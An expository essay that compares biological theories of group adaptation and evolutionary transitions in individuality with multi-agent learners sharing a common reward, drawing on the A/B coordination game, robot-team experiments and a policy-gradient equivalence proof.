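For a pair in the A/B game, the phenotypes are A-A, A-B, B-A and B-B, with W equal to 5, 0, 0 and 10 respectively. The program defines B-B as optimal, but it does not imply that any pair plays it. An adaptation can fall short of the best possible design, for instance because selection has not had enough time. A low payoff therefore does not by itself disqualify a pair stuck at A-A as a maximizer, which depends on whether selection would improve the pair.

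Anyone can write down such a program for any group, so it needs a justification. Gardner and Grafen look for that justification in six correspondences between the program and population genetics, which use two terms. There is "scope for selection" if at least one gene is expected to change in frequency, and "potential for positive selection" if at least one new genetic variant would increase when rare.

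| Correspondence | Clonal groups | Repression of competition | General case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. If all groups are optimal, there is no scope for selection. | holds | holds | fails |
| II. If all groups are optimal, there is no potential for positive selection. | holds | holds | fails |
| III. If all groups are equally suboptimal, there is no scope for selection. | holds | holds | fails |
| IV. If all groups are equally suboptimal, there is potential for positive selection. | holds | fails | fails |
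| V. If groups differ in optimality, there is scope for selection, and each gene's expected change equals its covariance with relative group fitness. | holds | holds | fails |
| VI. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, all groups are optimal. | holds | fails | fails |

The proofs are short for clonal groups. Statements I and III hold because the between-group term is zero if all groups have the same fitness, whether optimal or not. Statement II holds because a new variant cannot raise a group above the maximum. Statement IV holds because an individual's genotype determines the phenotype of its whole group, so if some genotype produces a better group phenotype, introducing it is enough to create better groups. Statement V restates Price's equation without the within-group term. Statement VI follows from IV and V. If groups differed in fitness, there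 would be scope for selection, and if they were equally suboptimal, there would be potential for it, so if there is neither, all groups must be optimal.

In general, within-group selection can change gene frequencies even when all groups do equally well. For example, cheats may be replacing helpers at the same rate inside every group, and comparing the groups' fitness would not reveal it.

Under repression of competition, selection acts only between groups, but a better group phenotype may require several members to carry particular genes. While a new variant is rare, it may never occur in a group whose other members carry the genes it needs to improve the group. A population can therefore be stable against every rare variant even though all of its groups are worse than they could be. Without IV, the argument for VI also fails.

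### The A/B game in a population

Suppose a large population contains individuals that always choose A and others that always choose B. They pair at random, play the game once, and have offspring in proportion to their payoff. The offspring inherit their parent's choice and also pair at random. Both members of a pair receive the same payoff, so the setup is an example of repression of competition.

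Let x be the frequency of B. A fraction x² of pairs are B-B and earn 10, and a fraction (1 − x)² are A-A and earn 5. The rest are mixed and earn nothing. The average payoff is W̄ = 10x² + 5(1 − x)², and the between-pair covariance is

Δx = 5x(1 − x)(3x − 1)/W̄

The sign depends only on 3x − 1, so B spreads above a frequency of one third and declines below it. If B starts at 10%, it falls to about 2% in one generation, because nine out of ten B individuals meet an A and leave no offspring. If it starts at 40%, it rises to 47%, 61%, 83% and 98% over the next four generations.

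The result is different when pairs are clonal, meaning that each consists of two copies of one founder. A B founder produces a B-B pair that earns 10, while an A founder produces an A-A pair that earns 5. The ratio of B to A therefore doubles every generation, however rare B is at first. If B starts at 1%, it exceeds 99% after 14 generations.

Partial relatedness gives results in between. If a fraction r of individuals are paired with a copy of themselves and the rest pair at random, a very rare B earns 10r on average and A earns 5, so B can spread from any starting frequency if r is greater than one half. If r is lower, B spreads only when its frequency exceeds (1 − 2r)/(3(1 − r)), which is about 22% for r = 0.25.

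IV and VI fail in an all-A population with random pairing. Every pair earns 5, half the maximum, so all pairs are equally suboptimal. A rare B individual nearly always meets an A and earns nothing, and choosing B only some of the time also lowers the payoff against a partner who chooses A. There is therefore no potential for positive selection, and the population is stable.

In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) point out that individuals who each maximize their own fitness can end up with low average fitness. This can happen in both a prisoner's dilemma and a Stag Hunt, in which hunters do best by chasing a stag together but can safely catch hares alone. They add that a population that follows the usual equations for evolution in games does not always reach a state that is stable against newcomers. They therefore doubt that the links between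 selection and optimization extend to games at all, even when the supposed maximizer is an individual.

### What counts as scope for selection

In their earlier paper on group adaptation, Okasha and Paternotte question whether clonal groups are the better case. The answer depends on what "scope for selection" means. What they call the actual definition requires that some gene now present in the population be expected to change in frequency. The possible definition, which Grafen used in his earlier work on individuals, requires only that some imaginable gene would change in frequency if individuals carried it.

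The A/B population shows the difference when the frequency of B is exactly one third. One ninth of pairs are B-B, four ninths are A-A and four ninths are mixed. Pairs differ greatly in fitness, yet the frequencies of A and B do not change (Δx = 0). On the actual definition, this contradicts V, which requires scope for selection whenever groups differ. On the possible definition, V holds, because a gene that happened to occur only in members of B-B pairs would triple its frequency in one generation.

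In Okasha and Paternotte's own example, groups of four do better with two individuals of each type than with four of the same type. The population settles into a stable mixture in which groups differ but no gene changes in frequency. But in the A/B game, the balance at one third is unstable, so any small disturbance pushes the population towards A or B.

The possible definition instead creates a problem for clonal groups. Members of a clone can differ in fitness despite having the same genes, for instance because some receive more help. An imaginable gene that only the luckier members carried would then spread, even if all groups were optimal, so I and III fail. I and III hold only if the members also have equal fitness, and then they hold because of the equal fitness, not clonality.

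| | Actual definition | Possible definition |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal groups | I to V hold, if group fitness depends only on genes | II, IV and V hold; I and III need equal fitness as well |
| Repression of competition | I to IV hold; V fails | I to V hold |

Gardner and Grafen reject correspondence IV under repression of competition, but this table includes it. Okasha and Paternotte argue that the proof for individual organisms similarly assumes that mutation can produce any possible phenotype, even if this takes several mutations at different places in the genome. One could likewise assume that several group members mutate at the same time. If so, equal fitness within groups, which a common reward provides, is both necessary and sufficient for all the correspondences on the "possible" definition.

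The parallel is fair when the mutations occur, but less so afterwards. An asexual organism with two new mutations passes both to its offspring together. Suppose that both members of one A/B pair mutate to B. They earn 10 while everyone else earns 5, so B increases in that generation. But their offspring then pair at random, nearly all with A, and leave no offspring. The simultaneous mutation satisfies the formal condition for one generation but gives B no way to spread. Whether equal payoffs lead a population to the best group phenotype also depends on whether good combinations of members stay together.

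Okasha and Paternotte do not choose between the two definitions, but they argue that the correspondences can hold for the wrong reason. In a clonal group of aphids that never interact, all members may have equal fitness simply because each is equally well adapted. In Williams's terms, this is a fortuitous group benefit. They say such aphids have identical fates, whereas members of a group with a mechanism that equalizes fitness have a common fate.

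To distinguish coincidental equality from equality produced by a mechanism, Okasha and Paternotte ask what would happen if some members of the group carried a different version of the gene. If each aphid's fitness then depended on its own version, the earlier equality was a coincidence, but if fitness stayed equal, a mechanism must be responsible. A team with a common reward passes this test, since changing one member's policy still leaves both payoffs equal. But so do two robots that work in separate rooms and each receive the combined value of their crates. In their case the mechanism is the designer's reward rule, and the robots are no more integrated than the aphids.

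### Colonies with sterile workers

Gardner and Grafen's model treats all group members as interchangeable, so it does not directly cover the insect colonies that biologists coined the word "superorganism" to describe. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to colonies with one queen and N workers who can never reproduce. Only the queen has offspring, so her fitness is the colony's fitness and there is no selection within the colony. The workers' payoffs are not equal to the queen's, but the workers have no reproduction of their own to compete over.

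Twyman and Gardner consider three cases: the colony's phenotype depends on the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both. All six correspondences hold in each case. This is expected in the queen's case, because the workers are in effect an extension of her body and the result reduces to Grafen's earlier one for single organisms. The correspondences would hold for the same reason in a team run entirely by one controller.

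When the workers' genes control the colony, relatedness matters. One can then write the between-colony covariance as a product:

cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) = (effect of the workers' score on colony fitness) × (relatedness between queen and workers) × (variance of the queen's score)

If the queen is unrelated to the workers, this is zero. A colony with excellent workers has more offspring, but the offspring do not inherit the genes that made the workers excellent. V is still formally correct, because it predicts no change and none occurs, but Twyman and Gardner call this trivial. Any relatedness above zero is enough for selection to act on the workers' genes. They think this helps explain why queens in many species later evolved to mate with several males, which lowers relatedness but can produce a larger workforce.

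The rough counterpart in machine learning is whether training changes the policies that produced the success. If an algorithm updates one network while the team uses other, unrelated networks to choose its actions, good teamwork does not affect later policies, even though all members share the reward.

The result also requires a single queen and completely sterile workers, a combination biologists have found only in some stingless bees and some ants. If workers lay some eggs, or if a colony has several queens, selection within the colony returns and all six correspondences fail. Like West and colleagues, Gardner and Grafen recommend the analogy wherever selection within the group is negligible.

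Twyman and Gardner also test IV differently. They introduce whole groups into the population, as if a colony had migrated from elsewhere, whereas Gardner and Grafen introduced rare individuals. They suggest that this approach might also give full justification under repression of competition. In the A/B game, a migrant B-B pair earns twice as much as its neighbours, but if its offspring pair at random, they do no better than the offspring of the double mutants. The suggestion works better if pairs reproduce as pairs, so that a B-B pair produces more B-B pairs. This would make partners alike again, which was the advantage of clonal pairs.

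### Cloned robots and graded rewards

Engineers who evolve controllers for robot teams have to decide how similar the team members should be and whether to select individuals or whole teams. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compares all four combinations of these choices. Ten small robots search a 50 by 50 cm arena for tokens and push them to a white wall. A neural network controls each robot, and a 256-bit genome encodes the network's 32 connection weights. The researchers evolve the controllers in simulation and then transfer them to real robots.

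In a homogeneous team, all ten robots have the same genome. In a heterogeneous team, each robot has its own, and teammates are no more similar than robots from different teams. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its own fitness. Under team selection, a team's chance of supplying a parent is proportional to the total fitness of its robots, and if the team is heterogeneous, the algorithm picks a member at random as the parent. In every case, the algorithm combines two parents' genomes in some matings and flips each bit of the new genome with a probability of 0.05.

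Each combination faces three tasks:

- Six small tokens, which one robot can move alone. Each gives 1 fitness point to the robot that delivers it.
- Four large tokens, which need at least two robots. Each gives 1 point to every member of the team.
- A mixture of small and large tokens, in which robots that cooperate pay a cost in individual fitness.

Waibel and colleagues found that the best combination of team composition and selection method depends on how much cooperation the task requires. Price's equation helps explain why the selection method matters only in some cases. In a homogeneous team, individual and team selection both choose a genome with probability proportional to the team's total fitness, so they are equivalent. In a heterogeneous team, individual selection lets a robot outcompete its teammates, while team selection prevents this by picking the parent at random from the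 team.

The large tokens instead remove competition within the team through the payoffs. All ten robots have equal fitness, so individual and team selection are equivalent even in heterogeneous teams. But it still matters whether teammates are clones or strangers. If a mutation makes a robot better at lifting a token together with another robot like itself, a mutant in a homogeneous team has nine suitable partners. In a heterogeneous team, its partners will usually lack the mutation, much like those of a rare B among A individuals. Clones need not always win, though, because a heterogeneous population also tests ten times as many genomes per generation.

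Rosseau and colleagues also used their graded reward, which counts a partner's payoff in proportion to shared genes, in an experiment on who meets whom. The experiment has eight communities of eight learners, and each community has its own genotype. Learners cannot recognize their partners, so each uses a single strategy with everyone. Each learner has nine neighbours on average, and the experimenters vary how many come from other communities. If a link between communities is one tenth as likely as a link within one, about 56% of a learner's neighbours share its genotype. If both kinds of link are equally likely, only 11% do. Learners cooperated more when links between communities were rare, when the benefit of cooperation was large relative to its cost, and when they received the graded reward. Some cooperation also appeared with ordinary individual rewards.

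The graded reward has no effect in the A/B game because both members already receive the same payoff P. With a share h of common genes, each gets P + hP, which multiplies every number in the table by 1 + h and leaves the threshold at one third. Relatedness in nature gives an individual a stake in its partner's success, and it also makes the partner more likely to have the same genes and therefore to make the same choice. A common reward reproduces only the stake, but the clonal A/B pairs escaped from A because the partners made the same choice.

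### How far equal payoffs justify a group goal

Gardner and Grafen say that repression of competition partly justifies treating a group as an individual. Four of the six correspondences hold, but for a population stuck at A they provide less than two thirds of a full justification. The correspondences are all conditional statements, and Grafen has pointed out that such a statement can be trivially true because its condition is not met. In the all-A population, the pairs are not optimal and do not differ from one another, so I, II and V are trivially true. III correctly predicts that nothing will change. IV and VI, which would connect this lack of change to the pairs' goal, are both false.

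Full justification would not guarantee success either, because a clonal group can satisfy all six correspondences and still never reach its optimum. Okasha and Paternotte stress that the correspondences are compatible with severe limits on which phenotypes can arise. But if some genotype would give a clonal group a better phenotype, selection favours that genotype as soon as it appears. This is a good reason to say that the group's traits evolved for the sake of the group's success. Under equal payoffs alone, selection can act against a change that would double the group's payoff, as it does with a rare B.

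A common reward therefore aligns the interests of a team's members, but on Gardner and Grafen's account it only partly justifies treating the team as the maximizer. Okasha and Paternotte's possible definition strengthens the case if we also assume that the right members can change together. Whether they can depends on how the team learns, and the reward does not help them do so. Where that assumption fails, each member's behaviour is still easy to explain as the best response to its partners, and Gardner and Grafen consider it safer to ascribe social adaptations to individuals.

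## The export of fitness to the group

Every colony of volvocine algae, from the small sheets of *Gonium* to the balls of *Volvox*, grows from a single cell, so its cells are clones with little reason for conflict. Yet only the larger species have cells that give up reproduction. In *Eudorina*, a ball of 16 to 64 cells, the cells are all alike and all reproduce. Michod concludes that close kinship is fundamental for a group to become an individual, but is not enough. In his view, the cells must also lose fitness while the group gains it, which biologists call the export, or transfer, of fitness.

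Members with aligned fitness gain and lose together, but each may still be able to succeed alone. If fitness moves to the group, its members can no longer succeed separately. If something similar were true of a team of learners, that would be a reason to ascribe the goal to the team and not to its members. A common reward alone does not provide that reason.

### Two specialists

Michod treats fitness as survival multiplied by reproduction. A cell that puts everything into one of them has a fitness of zero alone, because it either dies before it can divide or lives on without offspring. In a group, the cells' contributions add up. If v is a cell's contribution to survival and b its contribution to reproduction, the fitness of the group is the product of the two averages:

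W = v̄ × b̄

A simple calculation with two cells shows what specialization can do.

| Two cells, each written as (v, b) | Average fitness of the cells alone | Fitness of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Generalists: (0.4, 0.4) twice | 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

Michod calls the difference between the two columns the covariance effect. The product of two averages equals the average product minus the covariance, so W = average(vb) − cov(v, b). The specialists' average product is zero and their covariance is −0.25, so their group's fitness comes entirely from one being good at what the other cannot do. The generalists do not differ, so their covariance is zero and adds nothing to their group's fitness.

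Specialization helps here only because generalists are rather bad at both tasks. Two cells at (0.6, 0.6) would reach 0.36 and do better than the specialists, and two at (0.5, 0.5) would do equally well. Michod hypothesizes that generalists perform worse as colonies get larger. A volvocine cell needs its basal bodies both to anchor its flagella and to divide. A flagellum can keep beating without them for up to five divisions, enough to make 32 cells. In larger colonies, the growing embryos also add drag, and colonies sink if they cannot swim.

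Michod's group measured this cost in a mutant of *Volvox carteri* whose small cells swim for a day and then start to reproduce. Each swimming cell contributed a force of 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ dynes, compared with 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ in normal colonies. (Michod cautions that the two strains may differ in other genes as well.)

The table also contains a trap like the one in the A/B game. If only one of the two generalists becomes a specialist, the group's averages are 0.7 and 0.2, and its fitness falls from 0.16 to 0.14. Similarly, if two robots split their effort between picking and packing and both received W as a common reward, neither would gain by specializing fully unless the other did too.

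In *Volvox carteri*, cells in both roles have the same genome. A gene called regA stops the small cells from growing and dividing, and a cell's size after an uneven division determines whether the gene switches on. Michod and Aurora Nedelcu traced regA's origin to a gene in the single-celled ancestor. That gene probably helped the cell survive bad times by postponing reproduction, and in *Volvox* it came to be switched on in particular cells rather than at particular times. When a mutation disables regA, the small cells reproduce again and lose their flagella, which harms the colony.

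### Counting members or counting groups

In 1988, the biologists Damuth and Heisler distinguished two meanings of "group fitness". In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the total or average number of members it produces. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), it is the number of new groups it produces. In an example from Bourrat's *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023), one group produces eight cells and two new groups, while another produces six cells and three new groups. The first group therefore has higher MLS1 fitness, but the second has higher MLS2 fitness.

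A designer can define a team reward in the style of either MLS1 or MLS2. Suppose teams of two robots collect cups and saucers, and an order is one of each. One team brings six cups and two saucers, for eight items and two complete orders. Another brings three of each, for six items and three orders. A reward that averages the members' items, as in MLS1, favours the first team, while a reward for complete orders, as in MLS2, favours the second. Rewarding a team only for winning a match is also in the style of MLS2, because adding up how far each player ran doesn't determine who won.

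The resemblance to MLS2 is limited, however, because counting orders evaluates the team as a whole, but the team does not produce other teams. Under either definition, each robot gets the same reward as its partner, and its learning algorithm uses that reward in the same way. The two definitions coincide in the A/B game. The payoff there depends on the pair's joint choice, but it is also the average of the members' rewards because both members receive it.

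Samir Okasha describes a transition in individuality as a shift from MLS1 to MLS2. At first a group's fitness is the average fitness of its cells, then it is proportional to that average, and in the end it is no longer proportional. He regards this final independence as a fact about the organisms. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr treat MLS1 and MLS2 as modelling approaches that suit different stages of a transition. Bourrat finds both views unsatisfactory because he thinks that Okasha's independence disappears when one measures fitness properly, and that Godfrey-Smith and Kerr don't explain where the group's own fitness comes from. In his account, an individual is a summary of what happens to its parts, and treating a group as an individual is justified if it makes predictions easier or allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible.

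### Did the cells really lose fitness?

In an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, fitness seemed to move from cells to groups. Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and colleagues let groups of bacteria reproduce as groups for many generations, through a life cycle with one phase resembling a body and another resembling a germ line. They then compared 14 evolved lineages with 15 ancestral ones. The evolved groups were more likely to survive a generation in competition with an ancestral strain, which suggested higher group fitness, but they contained fewer cells, which suggested lower cell fitness.

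Hammerschmidt, Rose and their co-author Paul Rainey later joined in a critique of this reading. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) point out that the experiment measured groups over a full group generation, but measured cells over only part of it and partly in a different environment. Such a comparison can mislead even with a single kind of organism. Two identical plants produce different numbers of seeds if one gets more water, but the difference doesn't mean that one is fitter.

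Bourrat and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure the fitness of a cell that lives in a group:

- Its growth within the group. This leaves out the birth and death of whole groups, and it is the right measure for a cancer that is taking over a body.
- Its growth alone, if it could not form a group. This leaves out everything that happens inside groups.
- Its growth over the whole life cycle. This counts all the cells in the population over time, whether they multiply inside groups or found new ones.

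The first two measures have no fixed relation to the fitness of the group. In their model, a mutation that makes groups grow faster also makes cells grow faster within groups, but has no effect on how fast cells grow when living alone. But once the mix of group sizes is stable, the cells' growth rate over the whole life cycle always equals the growth rate of the groups. If groups have six cells on average, there are six times as many cells as groups, so when the number of groups doubles in a month, the number of cells does too. Cells could keep multiplying faster than groups only if the average group size increased without limit.

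Bourrat and colleagues prove this for a large class of models with different group sizes. They accept that the evolved *Pseudomonas* groups had fewer cells, but argue that the decline does not show that the cells lost fitness to the group. With a common reward, the equality is immediate, because a member's return and the team's return over the same steps are the same number. They can seem to diverge only if someone compares different periods. A robot that spends ten minutes clearing an aisle delivers nothing in that time, but over the whole shift it receives the same total reward as its team.

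The same critique suggests looking at traits instead. In one of its models, cells divide their effort between growth and the survival of the group. A cell does best alone if it puts all its effort into growth, but in a group it does better if it puts some into survival. Evolution in groups therefore increases the effort put into survival, which makes the cells worse at living alone. This trade-off between the two traits explains the pattern without any transfer of fitness to the group.

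Such trade-offs sometimes break. Two of the evolved *Pseudomonas* lineages survived better as groups without having fewer cells, apparently because a genetic switch let them change quickly between the stages of their life cycle. Cyanobacteria provide an older example. The oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so some single-celled species photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen by night. *Anabaena*, which grows in filaments, does both at once in different cells. Bourrat and colleagues propose that a broken trade-off is a better sign of a transition than falling cell fitness, but concede that trade-offs also break in other circumstances.

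### What a member could achieve alone

In *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Deborah Shelton and Michod (2020) say that the export of fitness never depended on cells having less actual fitness than their group. In their models of small clonal groups, cell fitness and group fitness are equal by definition. Counterfactual fitness falls during the transition instead. This is the fitness that a cell with the same traits would have if it lived alone. Shelton and Michod admit that Michod's earlier wording, which omitted the "would have", may have confused his critics.

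This baseline also divides the effect of selection into two parts. Let w be a cell's actual fitness and Ω its counterfactual fitness, both relative to the population's average fitness. If trait z passes unchanged to the offspring, its average changes by

Δz̄ = cov(w − Ω, z) + cov(Ω, z)

The first term is the change that depends on groups, and the second is the change that would have happened without them. In a herd of fast deer, where speed helps each animal individually, the first term is zero.

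The division works well for robots with a common reward, a case in which the regression on individual and group traits gave a misleading result. In the example with separate rooms, each robot receives its pair's total. Suppose that half of the pairs lift only large crates (worth 5) and the other half only small ones (worth 2.5). A robot that lifts large crates earns 10 in its pair and 5 alone, while one that lifts small crates earns 5 and 2.5. The first earns twice as much as the second in both situations, so relative success is the same and the group term is zero. The baseline therefore correctly identifies robots that merely share a reward. In the original storeroom, neither robot can lift anything alone, so the whole difference between A and B depends on the pair.

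Bourrat and colleagues find counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have alone, useful for detecting trade-offs, but they object to saying that fitness moves from the cell to the group. A cell cannot transfer fitness that it would have had only if it lived alone. Counterfactual fitness does not drive the group's evolution either. In yeast that evolves to grow in clusters, elongated cells have an advantage because more of them fit into a cluster, while round cells do better alone. The clusters would evolve in the same way even if elongated cells did better alone too.

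The critics seem right to object to the word "export", and Shelton and Michod's position does not depend on it. Both sides agree that actual fitness is the same at both levels in a stable population, and that cells can lose the ability to live alone. An engineer can look for a similar loss in a team by taking out one member and measuring what it can do. Finding one would show that the member depends on the team, but not that it has stopped pursuing a goal of its own, just as a surgeon who could not run a hospital alone may still have personal ambitions.

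### Payoffs that depend on combinations

Another way to decide whether fitness belongs to a group is to look at how its parts combine. In *Design for an Individual*, Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) ask how groups can differ in fitness in a way that is not a by-product of differences among their members. They hypothesize that the relations between the parts must form a non-decomposable function, and they borrow a precise version of this idea from neural networks. A function with yes-or-no inputs is linearly separable if each input can be given a weight so that checking whether the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to more than a threshold always gives the right answer. If no weights work, the function is not linearly separable, and no input has a fixed contribution of its own.

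Whether the pair in the A/B game gets paid is a function of this kind. Suppose choosing B counts as "yes", with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t. The pair is paid for A-A, so a sum of 0 must exceed t, which makes t negative. The pair is not paid for a mismatch, so neither w₁ nor w₂ may exceed t. Then w₁ + w₂ is at most 2t, which is less than t because t is negative, so the pair should not be paid for B-B. But it is, so no weights work. A rule that one robot must pick while the other packs has the same structure, since the robots get the reward only if they do different jobs. The pay in separate rooms, by contrast, is just a sum.

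By this standard, the reward in the A/B game depends on the pair in a way that the reward in separate rooms does not. But this dependence comes from the designer's reward table, which was set before either robot had learned anything, so it cannot show that training turned the pair into an individual. Watson and colleagues also expect an individual's behaviour to be more than its parts' separate behaviour, because the parts integrate information and act collectively. A trained pair that always plays B-B does not do this. Each robot would choose B whatever the other did, so describing each one separately fully describes the pair.

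Watson and colleagues also care about relations because selection between groups cannot explain how groups first became units of selection, since it only works once they are. Genetic relatedness explains why cells cooperate if they already interact mostly with relatives, but not how they came to interact that way. Nor does relatedness explain complex cells, which began as a union of unrelated bacteria.

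One proposed solution is ecological scaffolding. Microbes might form mats around the stems of reeds, for instance, so that the reeds divide them into groups. Better mats then spread to new stems, and the microbes evolve traits that hold a mat together. Eventually they no longer need the reeds. (Watson and colleagues add that microbes might instead evolve ways to leave.)

A common reward is also a scaffold, since the designer supplies it from outside. Ordinary team training gives the members no way to replace it. If the designer of a hundred warehouse robots switched to individual rewards and continued training, a robot that had learned to make way for others could learn to block them, and nothing in the algorithm would stop it. An animal's body, by contrast, has its own defences against cells that begin to multiply at the body's expense.

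### Nothing reproduces in ordinary training

The microbiologist Paul Rainey writes that in a transition, formerly independent entities become parts of a new unit and "share a reproductive fate". The members of a pair that learns to play B-B share no such fate, because the pair's success does not produce more pairs.

The members can also separate without much difficulty. Suppose a learner has settled on B and the designer gives it a new partner that always chooses A. The learner starts with an estimate of 9.5 for B and about 0.25 for A, because its old partner chose A in 5% of rounds. With a step size of 0.1, each unrewarded choice of B reduces the estimate for B by a tenth. After about 35 rounds it falls below the estimate for A, and the learner moves to A, where it now earns 5. A small *Volvox* cell cannot regain the ability to reproduce in a comparable way unless a mutation disables regA.

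Members of other teams may be harder to retrain, particularly if they have specialized for a long time. But a robot that has only ever packed orders can usually start learning to pick them as soon as its reward depends on picking, because the learning algorithm still works for that robot alone.

Training also differs in that it copies the team's reward to the members without taking any from them. The idea of export began with altruism, in which one individual gives up some of its own fitness so that others benefit. Under a common reward, no member can sacrifice its own reward for the team's, because whatever raises the team's reward raises its own by the same amount. If two robots specialize, one in picking and the other in packing, and reach W = 0.25, each of them receives 0.25. The zero in the specialists' row of the table is what each would earn alone, and neither robot receives it while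 the team is working. So nothing about the reward suggests that the members' goal has moved to the team.

### Selection at two levels

Some training schemes do contain selection at more than one level. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built one to solve social dilemmas, in which selfish play ruins the result for everyone. Five agents at a time play one of two games, each for 1,000 steps:

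- In Cleanup, an agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects. Waste accumulates in a separate part of the map, and apples stop growing unless someone goes there to clean, which pays nothing.
- In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Agents that pick as fast as they can destroy the supply.

Each agent receives its own points, so this is not a common reward. A small neural network, the reward network, adds a bonus or penalty to those points based on what each of the five agents has recently earned. One agent's success can therefore raise or lower another's reward. A separate policy network chooses the agent's actions and learns from the adjusted points.

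Over a longer period, an evolutionary algorithm copies the more successful networks with small random changes. In the main version of the scheme, all five agents in a game use the same reward network but have different policies. A policy's chance of being copied depends on the points its own agent collected, while a reward network's chance depends on the combined points of all five agents.

Wang and colleagues compared this with versions in which each agent had its own reward network or none. They also varied how they matched agents, drawing players at random from a population of 50 in some versions and sorting them in others so that cooperative agents played with one another.

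| How agents meet | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | none | total of 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| At random | one per agent | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Sorted by cooperativeness | none | same as at random |
| Sorted by cooperativeness | one per agent | very good in both |
| At random | shared by all five | as good as the best sorted version |

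When agents had their own reward networks and met at random, the networks tended to evolve selfishly. Sorting the agents fixed this, but sorting requires a reliable sign of who is cooperative, which the shared network did not need. A variant that used the agents' expectations of future reward instead of their recent earnings was less successful, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because agents first had to learn to predict well. The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find it rewarding when others were rewarded, while Harvest seemed to require something more complicated, perhaps to keep others from taking too many apples.

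This is closer to a transition than ordinary team training is, because the reward network multiplies according to how well the group does. The team itself does not multiply, since its five agents separate after each game and their policies soon play with a different reward network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is therefore not a standard case of multilevel selection, and they compare a reward network to a cultural norm that can spread independently of the success of the people who follow it. The policies still succeed or fail by their own points, and group success is the sum of those points, as in MLS1. The experiment shows that selection on groups can produce motives that favour the group. A designer who gives the members a common reward skips this step by aligning their incentives from the start.

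### Shaping what the members experience

Wang, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and Joel Leibo, who had worked on the shared reward network, later made a broader case with colleagues for comparing learning systems with major transitions, in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. The paper emphasizes a higher-level unit's control over its parts more than equal payoffs. The unit influences what its parts experience, and so what they do. For example, an animal's cells build a matrix around themselves that supports healthy cells and helps suppress harmful ones. During development, mammals produce too many cells and keep those that have formed the right connections.

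They describe a situation much like the A/B trap, in which no member gains by changing its behaviour alone but all would gain by changing together. If a higher-level unit competes with others of its kind, selection favours ways of arranging the members' experience so that they all switch at once. A pair stuck at A-A could escape if each member practised for a while with a partner that always chooses B. Against that partner B earns 10 and A earns nothing, so both members learn B, and when they meet again they play B-B. The reward table stays the same throughout. This would count in favour of a team-level goal if the arrangement were the team's own and had developed because it made teams more successful. In practice an engineer usually makes the arrangement, and then the engineer deserves the credit for the escape from A-A.

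Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite systems in which alignment arises during learning, including some where a global agent adjusts the incentives of a group of selfish learners. They also discuss hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level controller chooses which low-level controller acts and for how long. Such systems have a part that deals with the whole, unlike two separate learners with a common reward. These systems are difficult to train because the high level needs competent parts to choose from, while the parts need a signal of what would be useful to the whole.

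Another sign that a biological group is approaching a transition is that its parts tend to become simpler. Mitochondria came to depend on genes in the cell's nucleus, and the specialized castes of social insects have smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that clever parts may be more useful to the whole but are also harder to control. A common reward does not push a team's members to become simpler, and designers often want them to be as capable as possible. In human societies, language and institutions coordinate people on a large scale, but people have likewise remained capable individuals who move between overlapping groups, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that no discrete superorganism has emerged.

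## Whether learners with one reward are one optimizer or several

A robot that can learn to pick orders after years of packing them has its own learning algorithm, which suggests that a team of two such robots contains two optimizers. But Peshkin and colleagues proved that two members with a common reward can learn separately and still change in exactly the same way as a single learner that controls both.

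Their theorem covers policy gradient methods with factored policies. A single program could adjust the parameters of all members, or each member could adjust its own, knowing only its own observations, its own actions and the common reward. If both arrangements start with the same parameters and go through the same experience, they will have the same parameters after every update.

### Why the updates are equal

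Let h be a history, which records everything all members observed and did in one run. Let P(h) be its probability, R(h) its return, and w any parameter of member k. The proof is as follows.

1. The value of the joint policy is the average return over all possible histories, V = Σ P(h)R(h).
2. Only P(h) depends on the parameters, so the slope of V is ∂V/∂w = Σ R(h) ∂P(h)/∂w. The derivative of ln P(h) is the derivative of P(h) divided by P(h), so the slope also equals Σ P(h) R(h) ∂ln P(h)/∂w. This is an average over histories. A learner can estimate it without a model of the environment by acting, seeing which history occurs, and computing R(h) ∂ln P(h)/∂w for that history.
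3. P(h) is a product. Some of its factors describe the environment, such as the probability of the next state. The others are the probabilities with which the members chose their actions. Since the policy is factored, each of these contains the parameters of only one member.
4. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on w, and neither do the other members' terms, so their derivatives are zero. Only the terms for member k's own actions remain.
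5. Member k knows its own actions and their probabilities, and it receives R(h). It can therefore compute the same update to w as a single program would.
6. As long as the policies are the same, both arrangements produce each history with the same probability. Equal parameters and an equal history lead to equal updates, so the parameters are equal again at the start of the next run.

The published proof multiplies each reward only by the terms for earlier actions, which does not affect the argument.

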